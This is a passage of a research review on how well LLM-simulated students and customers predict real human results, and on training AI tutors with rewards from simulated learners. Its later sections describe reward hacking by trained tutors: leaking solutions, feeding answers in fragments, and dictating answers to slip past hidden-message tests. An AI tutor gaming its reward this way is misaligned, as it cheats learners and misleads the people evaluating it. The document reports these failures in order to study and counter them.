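| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The three shares are for the arithmetic problems.)

Even the two Llama models' higher scores are less encouraging than they look. The formula is equivalent to (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G)/2. The first part shows whether it matters which mistake the teacher explains, and the second shows whether any detailed message works better than a bare correction. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first part is only 0.02 and the second is 0.08, so most of its score comes from responding to detail, whether or not it is relevant. A tester who wants to compare explanations should report F_T − F_M separately.

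The likely cause is that the model solves the problem again itself. In one example, the student must solve |x + 1| = −14, and the simulated student has answered 13. The targeted message explains that an absolute value can never be negative and tells the student to check the right-hand side before removing the bars. The misaligned message discusses only how to treat the +1 inside the bars. After reading the misaligned message, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B still wrote that it had forgotten absolute values could not be negative. The teacher had not mentioned this, so the idea must have come from the model.

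Such a reply looks like learning. Very few models gave in with only a remark like "you're right" and a new answer. They usually explained the correction and connected it to the feedback, so a tester can't detect re-solving just by reading transcripts for thoughtful replies.

Models that were better at solving the problem without help tended to score lower on the SFS. The researchers measured this ability by how often a model corrected itself after generic feedback. If a model already does so 93% of the time, targeted feedback can raise its success rate by at most 7 percentage points. This ability is not the same as model size, since Qwen3-4B was the smallest of the seven models and still scored almost zero on the SFS.

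The reported relationship between strength and SFS also comes partly from how SFS is calculated. The measure of strength is F_G, and the formula subtracts half of F_G, so a higher F_G lowers the score unless the other shares rise too. The ceiling on improvement is a better reason to expect capable models to score poorly on this test. An independent measure of mathematical ability would show more clearly how strong the relationship is.

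The prompt gave the simulator the wrong answer but not the misconception that produced it. This may make the test seem unfair, because a simulator can't keep applying a misconception it hasn't identified. The researchers partly addressed this by asking each model to explain the wrong answer before it received any feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave explanations that fitted the intended misconception, but they abandoned them just as readily after the feedback. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback matched their own approach hardly helped either, and the highest score with that prompt was 0.14.

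A harder problem is that nobody gave the three messages to real students. A child who made a careless slip may correct it when a teacher says only that the answer is wrong. On a four-option question, a child who drops her wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right one time in three. Real students' F_G is therefore unlikely to be zero, and their SFS may be well below 1. The near-zero scores are still implausible for children with firm misconceptions, but the test can't show what score a faithful simulator should have.

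The researchers then tried to train two small models to respond more selectively. GPT-4o-mini wrote example replies for each kind of feedback. In these examples, the student corrected the answer after targeted feedback, but defended the original answer, kept it or became confused after misaligned or generic feedback. GPT-4o-mini then checked the examples and rejected those that broke these rules, which left 7,096 for arithmetic and 6,038 for Eedi.

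Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-4B's SFS by 0.555 on arithmetic and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Scores also rose substantially when the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other, so the models had learned more than the misconceptions in their training data.

Reinforcement learning improved the scores a little further. After targeted feedback, the model earned +1 for correcting its answer and −1 for failing to. After the other kinds, it lost 0.5 for correcting its answer and gained 0.5 for not correcting it. If the three kinds are equally common, the average reward is:

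[(2F_T − 1) + (½ − F_M) + (½ − F_G)]/3 = ⅔ × SFS

The researchers trained the models to maximise the same score they used to evaluate them. A higher score therefore shows that a model can learn selective behaviour, but it is not independent evidence that the behaviour resembles a student's. In three of the four combinations of model and collection, the models corrected themselves more often after targeted feedback without becoming more responsive to misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B on Eedi, corrections increased after both kinds of feedback.

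The researchers decided how a student ought to respond, and GPT-4o-mini wrote replies to match, so the training target included no real student behaviour. In those examples, a relevant explanation always works and a bare correction never does. A simulator trained this way may reject explanations of the wrong mistake well but, like StudentSim, accept poor explanations of the right one too easily. A better training target would record what students did after relevant and irrelevant messages, including how often a good explanation failed.

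### Matching the check to the use

Yuan and colleagues, who proposed the E0 to E4 grades for simulators, argue that what a simulator needs to reproduce depends on its purpose. Checking test questions mainly requires a realistic pattern of right and wrong answers, while training teachers also requires realistic learning, personality and emotion. A follow-up test measures a change in what the learner can do, so realistic answers at one moment are not enough.

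The table below lists each check and the uses it supports. The last check requires data on how real students respond to each kind of feedback, which none of the studies above collected. Even if a simulator passes every check, its results need to be compared with those of human follow-up tests.

| Check against real students | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Average scores match at each grade or skill level in the test | Setting the simulated learner's starting level |
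| The same questions are hard | Choosing questions and balancing the pre-test and post-test |
| The same wrong answers appear, consistently across similar problems | Finding the mistakes that an explanation should address |
| Messages match in type, length and correctness | Rehearsing tutoring conversations |
| Errors on each skill fall at a similar rate, from similar starting knowledge | Estimating how much practice a lesson needs |
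| Targeted feedback produces many more corrections than misaligned feedback | Rejecting explanations that miss the learner's difficulty |
| The rates of correction after each kind of feedback match students' rates | Comparing explanations that address the same difficulty |

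## Checking that simulated results predict human results

Simulated learners can replace students in choosing between explanations only if they do best after the same explanations as students do. To check this, a team randomly assigns students to different explanations of one idea, gives the same explanations to simulated learners, and compares how both groups do on the same test without help. Realistic behaviour is not enough, because a simulator might make believable mistakes and still do best after a different explanation than students do. Nor is it necessary, since the results might match even if the simulator writes nothing like a child.

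### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a team tests four explanations of how to add 1/3 and 1/4. The figures below are invented success rates on the follow-up test.

| Explanation (invented figures) | Students | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% |
| List of steps | 46% | 70% |
| Reasons in words | 50% | 55% |
| Worked example | 52% | 60% |
| Diagram | 55% | 75% |

**Rank agreement** is how closely the two orders match. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of explanations and counts the pairs that students and simulated learners put in the same order:

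tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), and random ordering gives 0 on average. Four explanations make six pairs. The simulated learners do better with the list of steps than with the worked example or the reasons in words, while the students do the reverse, so the two groups disagree on two pairs and agree on four. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

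**Error in effect size** is the difference between the simulated gain and the human gain. The diagram raises students' success by 15 points over no explanation and simulated learners' success by 45, an error of 30 points. The average error across the four explanations is about 24 points. This error matters most to a team deciding whether a better explanation is worth its cost. MacLellan's simulation of fraction practice predicted the right order but about twice the human benefit.

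**The rate of wrong decisions** is the share of choices in which the option the simulator scores higher is worse for students. If the team compared every pair, it would be wrong on two of six. Without ties, this rate is always (1 − tau)/2, so it adds nothing to tau. It becomes more informative when it covers only the decisions a team would actually make. If the team ignores simulated leads of less than 10 points, four pairs remain and the simulator is wrong on two of them, so the rate rises from a third to a half. Ignoring small leads does not help here because the simulator's largest error is scoring lists of steps much too high.

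The size of the loss from a wrong decision matters too. Choosing the list over the worked example would lower student success by 6 points. A team choosing the best of all four would pick the diagram and lose nothing, so whether a simulator's errors are harmful depends on the decision it is used for.

The students' results are also uncertain. With 200 students per explanation, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 5 points. If the diagram's true success rate is 3 points higher than the worked example's, the students tested will still do better with the worked example about 27% of the time. In those cases, even a perfect simulator would be judged wrong because of sampling error in the human data.

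A match between simulated and human rankings is stronger evidence when there are more explanations to rank. A simulator that guesses will order two explanations correctly half the time, but four only one time in 24.

### Predicting who scores well

Some studies instead report the correlation between simulated and real scores across students. This correlation can be high even when the simulator is wrong about every explanation, because scores usually vary far more between students than between explanations.

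Suppose students' scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points because of what they already knew. Half of the students receive explanation A and half receive explanation B, which raises scores by 3 points more. A simulator estimates everyone's prior knowledge perfectly but predicts that A has the 3-point advantage. Its predictions would correlate at 0.99 with the students' scores, even though it ranks the two explanations in the wrong order.

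Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence to simulate student learning behavior*, used GPT-3.5 to predict the post-test scores of 27 students who had watched two video courses. They tried nine set-ups, varying the information given to the model or how the prediction was requested. In the best set-up, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.59 in one course and 0.47 in the other. With so few students, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.27 to 0.79 and 0.11 to 0.72. Both correlations are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of nine set-ups.

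The best set-up gave the language model the relevant slides, the student's background and pre-test results, and two measurements made while the student watched the video. The researchers took pupil size as a sign of how well the student was following, and took how closely the student's eye movements matched those of other students as a sign of engagement. Engagement alone correlated at 0.62 with the post-test scores, so the language model added little or nothing to its best input. When GPT-3.5 received only the students' backgrounds, the course material and the test questions, it predicted that they would get almost every question wrong, and the correlation was zero.

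Relying on those measurements also limits the method's use as a substitute for human tests. To record a student's eye movements during an explanation, a team has to show her the explanation, and it could then give her the follow-up test itself.

In another experiment, Xu and Zhang used GPT-3.5 to predict the final exam scores of 4,524 students at Britain's Open University from only their earlier assessment scores. The predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual scores. This was higher than either correlation in the video courses, even though the prompt contained no teaching material and the simulator therefore could not have compared two explanations.

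*Classroom Simulacra* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of teaching. Over six weeks, eight instructors gave 12 one-hour online lectures on artificial intelligence to 60 elementary and high school students, who attended about three lectures each. A test of 10 to 12 questions followed every lecture. The simulator used a student's results on the first five questions and text from the relevant slides to predict whether the student would get the remaining questions right.

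The researchers added a step in which a language model learns from its wrong predictions. The model sees which answers the student got right and writes a reflection on why it misjudged them. A fresh copy that has not seen the results then makes the predictions again using the reflection. The system keeps the reflection that most improves the fresh copy's predictions and uses it when simulating other students.

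This step raised the correlation across lectures from 0.42 to 0.52 and the correlation across students from 0.02 to 0.42. The lecture figure is more relevant to a developer because it concerns the material taught rather than the students. However, with 12 lectures, the 95% interval around 0.52 runs from about −0.08 to 0.84, so neither the correlation nor its improvement is well established.

Even a reliable correlation across lectures would not answer the developer's question. The lectures covered different topics and had different tests, so a simulator could do well by recognising which tests were harder. It also received five of each student's real answers from each test, which already reflected how well the lecture had worked for that student. A developer testing a new explanation has no such answers. A more useful experiment would have taught the same topic in several ways and withheld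 all test results from the simulator.

### Comparisons with learners' opinions

Two studies from 2026 compare simulated results with what real learners thought of an AI system's teaching. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) describe an AI tutor at Abertay University in Dundee that answers questions (Chat), leads a student through a topic by questioning (Tutor) and sets quizzes (Quiz). They first tested it in more than 14,000 interactions with simulated learners of six profiles, and had a language model score its responses. They then offered it to the 41 students on a master's course in machine learning, eight of whom filled in a survey.

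| Function | Score in simulation | Students who agreed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answer quality 0.880, above target | 8 found the answers accurate and relevant |
| Tutor | Suitability of feedback 0.807, just above the 0.80 target | 3 thought it adapted well when they were unsure |
| Quiz | Match with course content 0.751, below the 0.80 target | 8 thought the questions matched the course |

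The simulated scores matched the students' results for Chat, but were too high for Tutor and too low for Quiz, so subtracting a fixed amount from each score would not have corrected them. The simulation also did not reveal a fault that made Quiz repeat questions, which two students reported.

The comparison is rough because a language model's average score and a count of students who agree with a statement are on different scales. The sample is also only eight students, all volunteers. Even if they had been chosen at random, unanimous agreement would be compatible with a true rate as low as 63%. Five had used LEA only once or twice. Three agreed both that they trusted its information and that they did not, so those three may have been agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

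The Tutor result is still informative because the simulation contained an early sign of the problem. LEA's responses had matched the learner's state less well for two of the weaker profiles, but the overall average hid this. One student described copying LEA's text back to it to move the conversation along. Rumble and colleagues also point out a circularity in their method. The formulas that generated the simulated learners' mental effort and motivation came from the same family as those LEA uses to estimate them, so LEA was partly recovering its own assumptions.

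*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) has far more data. In an earlier project, 321 first-year high school students in Japan answered biology questions, read feedback written by language models and rated it on six criteria, such as clarity. There were six types of feedback, including one that gave indirect hints and one that added university-level material. The researchers asked six language models to rate the same feedback the way the students would.

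The study compared the models' average rating with the students' for each combination of feedback type and criterion. The rank correlations across these 36 averages ranged from 0.06 for the weakest model to 0.64 for GPT-5. Adding students' personality traits to the prompt had unpredictable effects, raising the correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowering it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.53 to 0.10. Predicting individual students' ratings was harder. Many of the correlations were around 0.1 when the models had no examples of a student's earlier ratings. The best correlation reached 0.48 when they had the student's ratings of feedback on six other questions.

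The correlations for averages have a weakness similar to that of correlations across students. If students give high marks for clarity and low marks on another criterion regardless of the feedback, a model can achieve a high correlation by predicting which criteria get high marks. A developer needs to know whether the model ranks the six types of feedback as students do, which the combined figure does not show separately. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that the models overrated highly detailed feedback and feedback full of symbols. A simulator with the same tendency might favour long explanations that children find hard to follow.

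Neither study included a follow-up test, and students can misjudge their own learning, as those in the Turkish trial did. A simulator that perfectly reproduced their opinions would also have reproduced their misjudgements.

### Simulated customers

Researchers have compared simulated and real people on a larger scale for assistants that carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. They then had 31 language-model simulators play the same customers with the same assistant.

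The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to help because they volunteered more information, stayed polite and rarely complained when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, for example, compared with 29% of people's.

GPT-5.1 gave the conversations higher ratings than people did for how human the assistant seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task. As with LEA, the direction of the error depended on the question.

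Zhou, Sun and colleagues added their findings about human customers to one simulator's prompt to try to make it more realistic. Some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, but it suggests that fixing a simulator one visible trait at a time can make it less realistic overall. The study could not show whether simulators rank assistants correctly, because the people used only one assistant.

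In an earlier comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator affected the result. With GPT-4o as the assistant throughout, the success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks was 67.0% when one Claude model played the customer and 75.9% when a newer one did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

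They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They compared these results with simulation using expected calibration error. To calculate it, they took the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulated customers at each difficulty level, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels that people attempted more often.

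Ignoring the direction of the gap stops opposite errors from cancelling out. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On some moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% with people. These two gaps average 25.9 points. Averaging the success rates first would have given 30% in simulation and 34.9% with people, making the simulation look quite accurate.

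Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs and then used the same results in the comparison. An assistant that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, so some of the tasks at 0% were probably not impossible in simulation either. Choosing tasks this way would not easily explain the error on the moderate tasks. Their 60% rate was already below the simulated average, so new runs would probably give a slightly higher rate, further from the human one.

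The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The calibration error was 11.7 points for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 for Indians and 13.0 for the Standard American English speakers. A team that checked its simulator only on the best-predicted group would be overconfident in its results for the others.

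### Faults that realism checks miss

Teams often judge a simulator by how realistic it seems, so Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such checks detect faults. They used records of real people working with assistants on websites, games, designs and similar projects. A language model replayed each person's part with a new assistant, and the researchers planted one of ten faults in the simulated user, such as pursuing another goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work or favouring a particular assistant.

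Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected favouritism towards one assistant, although it changed the assistants' scores and ranks. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' set of checks detected all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the checks, and an independent team might find faults that these checks miss.

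They also compared six simulators on nine assistants whose ranking they already knew from real users' reactions. The SimulatorArena simulator ranked the assistants most accurately, with a tau of 0.67. The researchers' own simulator, built on the language model Sonnet 5, behaved more like real users in general patterns and in individual conversations, but its tau was only 0.44. Of the 36 possible pairs of assistants, the SimulatorArena simulator put about 6 in the wrong order and the researchers' simulator about 10. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support choosing a simulator for its realism alone.

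The known order of the assistants is based on real users' satisfaction scores. The researchers calculated these scores after a language model classified the users' reactions as acceptance, correction, rejection and so on. The same model labelled the simulated users' reactions, so its errors might make the real and simulated rankings agree more than they should. The scores also don't measure whether the assistants taught people anything.

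### What carries over to learning

The percentages from these studies do not apply to simulated learners. A customer changing a flight already knows her name, her dates and what she wants, all of which can go in a simulator's prompt. A child in a follow-up test has to use knowledge she did not have before the explanation. The success rates for customers are also closer to assisted success, since the assistant is present and carries out most of the task.

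The reasons for the errors carry over better to simulated learners. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail makes a weak assistant look capable, much as a simulated learner who re-solves the problem makes a weak explanation look effective. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, two assistants had to produce a logo and a banner. One delivered the image files and the other only instructions for making them, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

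Planting faults would also work for testing the checks on simulated learners. A team could build one learner that corrects its answer after any message, another that never changes its answer, and a third that does better with longer explanations regardless of their content. If any of these passes the team's checks, the checks are not strict enough for approving a real simulator. The check on favouritism is especially important when the simulated learner and the assistant use the same language model, since the learner may find that model's phrasing easier to follow than a child would.

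### The comparison still to be made

Neither these studies nor the earlier comparisons by MacLellan and by He-Yueya and colleagues compare simulated and human learning gains across several explanations of the same idea.

A research team could make the comparison on an online mathematics platform, using four unrelated topics, such as adding fractions and measuring angles, and six explanations of each. These should include a bare list of steps, an explanation of a mistake the student didn't make, and at least two good explanations of equal length. The good ones matter most because developers usually have to choose between two decent explanations.

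The team would run the simulated learners first and publish their predictions before any student took part. Because the explanations would be new, neither the team nor the language model could have access to the human results in advance, whereas MacLellan did.

The students would take a pre-test, then the platform would randomly assign each student one of the six explanations or none, separately for each topic. They would take an unaided test straight afterwards and another a week later, both including transfer items. With 3,500 students, each explanation would have 500 readers. The 95% interval for the difference between two explanations would be about ±6 percentage points on a single question, and narrower with several questions and a pre-test. The design gives 60 pairs of explanations to compare, though pairs from the same topic are not independent.

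The team would then need benchmarks for the three measures of agreement. If the team splits the students at random into two halves, the agreement between the halves gives a rough idea of how well any simulator could do with data this noisy. The simulator should also predict students' results better than simpler methods, such as choosing the longer explanation, asking teachers to vote or asking a language model which explanation is better. Otherwise, it may not be worth building.

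Researchers should report the results separately for beginners and stronger students, for different language backgrounds, and for the immediate and delayed tests. A simulator that doesn't forget realistically might rank explanations correctly on the day of the lesson but wrongly a week later. A comparison on four mathematics topics would provide little evidence about essay writing or chemistry, so a team working in those subjects would need its own comparison.

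## Training an assistant on a simulated learner's success

Several research teams train AI tutors on simulated learners' scores, but nobody has yet shown that these scores rank explanations in the same order as human students' scores do.

### The training loop

Suppose a team wants to train an assistant to explain 1/3 + 1/4. One round of reinforcement learning would go like this:

1. The assistant writes several explanations of the same problem.
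2. A simulated learner reads each one from the same starting state and takes a test.
3. The learner's success, or its gain over a pre-test, becomes the reward for that explanation.
4. The training program adjusts the assistant's weights to make highly rewarded explanations more likely.

The team then repeats the round with other problems. The simulated learner's weights stay fixed throughout. If they changed, scores could rise because the learner got better at fractions, not because the assistant got better at explaining them.

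A common method for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose the learner solves 25% of the test questions beforehand, and 40%, 50% and 75% after three explanations. The average is 55%, so training makes the third explanation more likely and the other two less likely. Rewarding the learning gains (15, 25 and 50 points) would have the same effect, because subtracting the same pre-test score from all three results doesn't change the differences between them. The team still needs the pre-test to report how much the learner improved.

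### A tutor trained on whole conversations

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues applied this loop to complete tutoring conversations. Their tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama 3.1 8B played the student. They chose mathematics problems with numerical answers that the student model could solve by itself between 1% and 60% of the time.

The tutor and the student held eight conversations about each problem, with up to 16 messages in each. After every conversation, the student wrote eight final solutions, and the share with the right answer was that conversation's solve rate. One training run covered about a fifth of the 10,000 training problems, or roughly 16,000 conversations and 128,000 final solutions. It took two days on four graphics processors and cost about $400.

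Because a leaked answer also raises the solve rate, the researchers added a score for teaching quality. A larger language model judged each conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for style, rejecting tutors who wrote very long messages or did most of the talking. It accepted a conversation only if all four verdicts were favourable. The main part of the reward was:

reward = S + (A − 1) × λ

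S is the solve rate, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation and 0 if not, so a rejected conversation loses λ, a weight the researchers choose.

Suppose the assistant gives away the answer in one conversation and the student then succeeds every time, while in another it only gives hints and the student succeeds 40% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the leaking conversation gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other gets 0.4, so leaking still gets the higher reward. With λ = 1, the leaking conversation gets 0. At that weight or higher, a rejected conversation can never get a higher reward than an accepted one.

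A tutor might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a risk that Scarlatos and colleagues point out for any training on scores from language models. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore used a different model to measure leakage after training. The results on 500 new problems were:

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
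| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The student could solve about 25% of the problems alone, and a rise of 36.2 points brought it to about 61%. This is close to the 66% that the tutor model could solve before training, as one would expect if the student mostly copied.

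Raising the penalty λ from 0 to a moderate 0.5 removed most of the leakage, a drop of 64 points, and reduced the improvement in solve rate by only 5 points. At λ = 1.5, the tutor leaked far less than it had before training and still raised the solve rate almost twice as much. When the researchers rewarded only the judge's approval, the solve rate rose by just 7.6 points, so rewarding the student's success did contribute something to training.

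The trend is uneven, however. Leakage was higher at λ = 1.0 than at 0.75, and the solve rate rose more at 1.25 than at either. The researchers give one result for each weight. A gap as large as that between 10.6% and 18.4% would rarely arise by chance in a final test of 500 problems, so the training runs themselves probably varied. A team should train several tutors at each weight before relying on such differences to choose one.

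GRPO may also explain why leakage persisted at λ = 1.0, where leaking should never be advantageous. If the judge rejects all eight conversations about a problem, they all lose the same amount, so the one that raised the solve rate most again ranks highest. The researchers also tried a stricter reward that gave every rejected conversation the same penalty, regardless of the student's success. At λ = 1.0, this lowered leakage to 5.3% but also reduced the gain in solve rate to 12.6 points.

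These solve rates all come from an open-book test on the problem just discussed, and the student can still see the whole conversation. A tutor could therefore supply the solution in small pieces, with an easy question after each, and leave the student to combine the pieces. The researchers saw tutors with low penalties do this, using fragments such as "2+3=?". They acknowledge that a real test of learning would come after a delay and require transfer.

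Neither of the judge's instructions covered whether the tutor's mathematics was right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation as good teaching even though the tutor gives a wrong answer. In the problem, someone using a calculator presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the student has to work out what the squaring key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81, said that this was the answer, and praised the student for figuring it out alone. Only the solve rate could have penalised this mistake.

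The solve rate may also undervalue a tutor that helps real students. An experimental version of LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the solve rate by 4.3 points, less than the untrained 7B tutor did. In the British school trial, students tutored by a supervised version of LearnLM did about as well as those with human tutors, or slightly better. The two results don't contradict each other, because the problems and conditions were different, but a developer who ranked tutors by the simulated student's solve rate would have put LearnLM near the bottom.

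### Hiding the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which shares two authors with the work on the 2025 tutor, tries to make leakage useless by changing the test. After the conversation, the student gets a different problem, and every message from the tutor is replaced with "(hidden)". The student's own messages remain, like notes from a lesson. The tutor receives a fixed penalty if a judge finds that it made a mathematical error or gave away the solution.

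The new problem has different numbers or a different story but is solved by the same method, so it is not a transfer item. For example, if the lesson was about the prime factors of 85,085, the new problem is to find those of 34,034.

Macina and colleagues also tested the 2025 tutor this way. They report gains as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25. The student gained 0.13 with the 2025 tutor and 0.14 with the same model before any tutor training. Training on open-book scores therefore produced no measurable benefit when the student faced a new problem and could no longer see the tutor's words. The 2025 tutor had not trained under the new conditions, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

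By the new study's standard, the 2025 tutor leaked in 83% of conversations and the untrained model in 93%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured 29.3% for the same untrained model. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define leakage. The earlier judge mainly rejected tutors that gave the answer at once or worked through the solution without the student. The new judge also counts naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question. *PEARL* (2026), another study of tutor training, counts key calculations as leakage but not general strategies. "What common denominator could you use?" might count as leakage in one study and good teaching in another, so leakage rates from different studies are not comparable.

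Hiding the tutor's words did not stop leakage by itself. When Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor without the penalty, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalty. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Leaking no longer increased the tutor's reward, but without the penalty it didn't reduce the reward either, so training did not discourage it. The comparison used one training run per version.

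A tutor can also get around the hiding of its messages by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The answer then appears in the student's own messages, which stay visible during the test. The researchers saw tutors do this during development and instructed the judge to reject such dictation.

Some of the gain did not come from teaching. One untrained tutor reached its length limit while reasoning, so 70% of its messages to the student were blank, yet the student still gained 0.10. The student may have benefited from trying the practice problem, as real students do. A control group that practised without a tutor would show how much of the best tutor's gain of 0.29 came from practice alone.

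Training also changed how the tutor taught. In simulated conversations from a separate benchmark, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the largest tutor's teaching moves, while requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. Human tutors assign it to prepare students to manage without help, but the benefit comes over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

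### Rewarding the student's next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a method that takes less computation and covers only the student's next reply. For existing tutoring conversations, they collected several possible next tutor messages, written by people and by three language models. A separate model then predicted the probability that the student's next reply would be correct, without a simulated student writing a reply or taking a test.

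GPT-4o also rated each message for accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and withholding the answer. The researchers combined the two results:

score = w × P + (1 − w) × Q

P is the predicted probability of a correct reply, Q is the teaching rating from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, usually 0.5. A larger w puts more weight on the student's success, whereas a larger λ in the formula used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues puts more on teaching quality. The researchers paired messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring one.

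The trained tutor's messages had an average predicted success of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its teaching ratings were almost the same as GPT-4o's.

One example shows how the trained tutor achieved higher predicted success. A student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. The human tutor reminded the student about the cost and said to try again, which had a predicted success of 0.33. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which scored 0.59. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which scored 0.84.

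The researchers found that the trained tutor raised the predictions mainly by asking for more manageable steps. Breaking a problem down this way can be good teaching, and they found that most of the tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic. But a student who can divide 50 by 2 may still be unable to work out a profit, so a higher score can mean an easier question rather than a better explanation. The researchers suggest that future work train on tests taken after the conversation.

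The predictions have weak support. The researchers checked them on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the students. They also asked two university students to rank messages from the human tutor, GPT-4o and the trained tutor by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The trained tutor's messages ranked best on average, but the raters barely agreed with each other (Kendall's tau was 0.06) or with the predictions (0.08).

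### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested StudentSim, their simulator trained on student records, as a source of reward for a chess tutor. They gave the tutor a position and a bad move that a real player had made there. The tutor wrote guidance, and a simulated player read it and chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was than the original, according to a chess engine.

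The engine measures advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the new move is d centipawns better than the old one, with d limited to the range from −1,500 to 1,500, the reward for move quality is:

tanh(d / 500)

The reward is about 0.20 for an improvement worth one pawn and 0.76 for one worth five pawns, and it increases little beyond that. An illegal move receives a reward of −1.

The researchers compared three tutors that started from the same model, which they had already trained on examples of chess guidance. One had no reinforcement learning. Another trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and the third with StudentSim, in the version that simulates a typical player. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' guidance on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written it. They produced 74 sets of ratings, each covering all three tutors:

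| Tutor | Free of seriously misleading errors | Guidance quality (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues argue that the comparison "isolates the reward model", since the tutors shared a starting point and the two trained ones used the same training settings. It does isolate the reward as a whole, but the rewards differed in more than the simulated player. The StudentSim reward also multiplied move quality by separate scores for teaching style and factual accuracy about the board, neither of which was part of the GPT-5.4 reward.

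The style and accuracy scores can each substantially reduce the reward for move quality. The style score is e^(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the guidance is in the preferred style. Guidance with p = 0.9 keeps 82% of its move-quality reward, while guidance with p = 0.1 keeps 17%. The accuracy score is e^(−3q), where q is a weighted average of the estimated probabilities of six errors, such as naming the wrong square or a piece that isn't there. Guidance with q = 0.5 keeps 22%.

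Both scores cover qualities that the human raters also judged. The researchers set the preferred style to Socratic (teaching through questions) and asked the raters to judge personalisation for a student who preferred that style. The StudentSim tutor's largest advantages, in personalisation and accuracy, are therefore on the two qualities that its reward scored directly. It beat the GPT-5.4 tutor on overall guidance by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and its greater accuracy and better questions could explain that lead too.

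Yang and colleagues reply that both scores depend on StudentSim because they are computed from the simulator's internal activity, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 does not expose. But the team trained the style score to imitate a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and took its examples of board errors from a rule-checking chess program and GPT-5.4's labels. Similar checks could be applied directly to the tutor's text and used with any simulated student. A fairer comparison would add at least two tutors, one trained on StudentSim's moves alone and another on GPT-5.4's moves with both checks.

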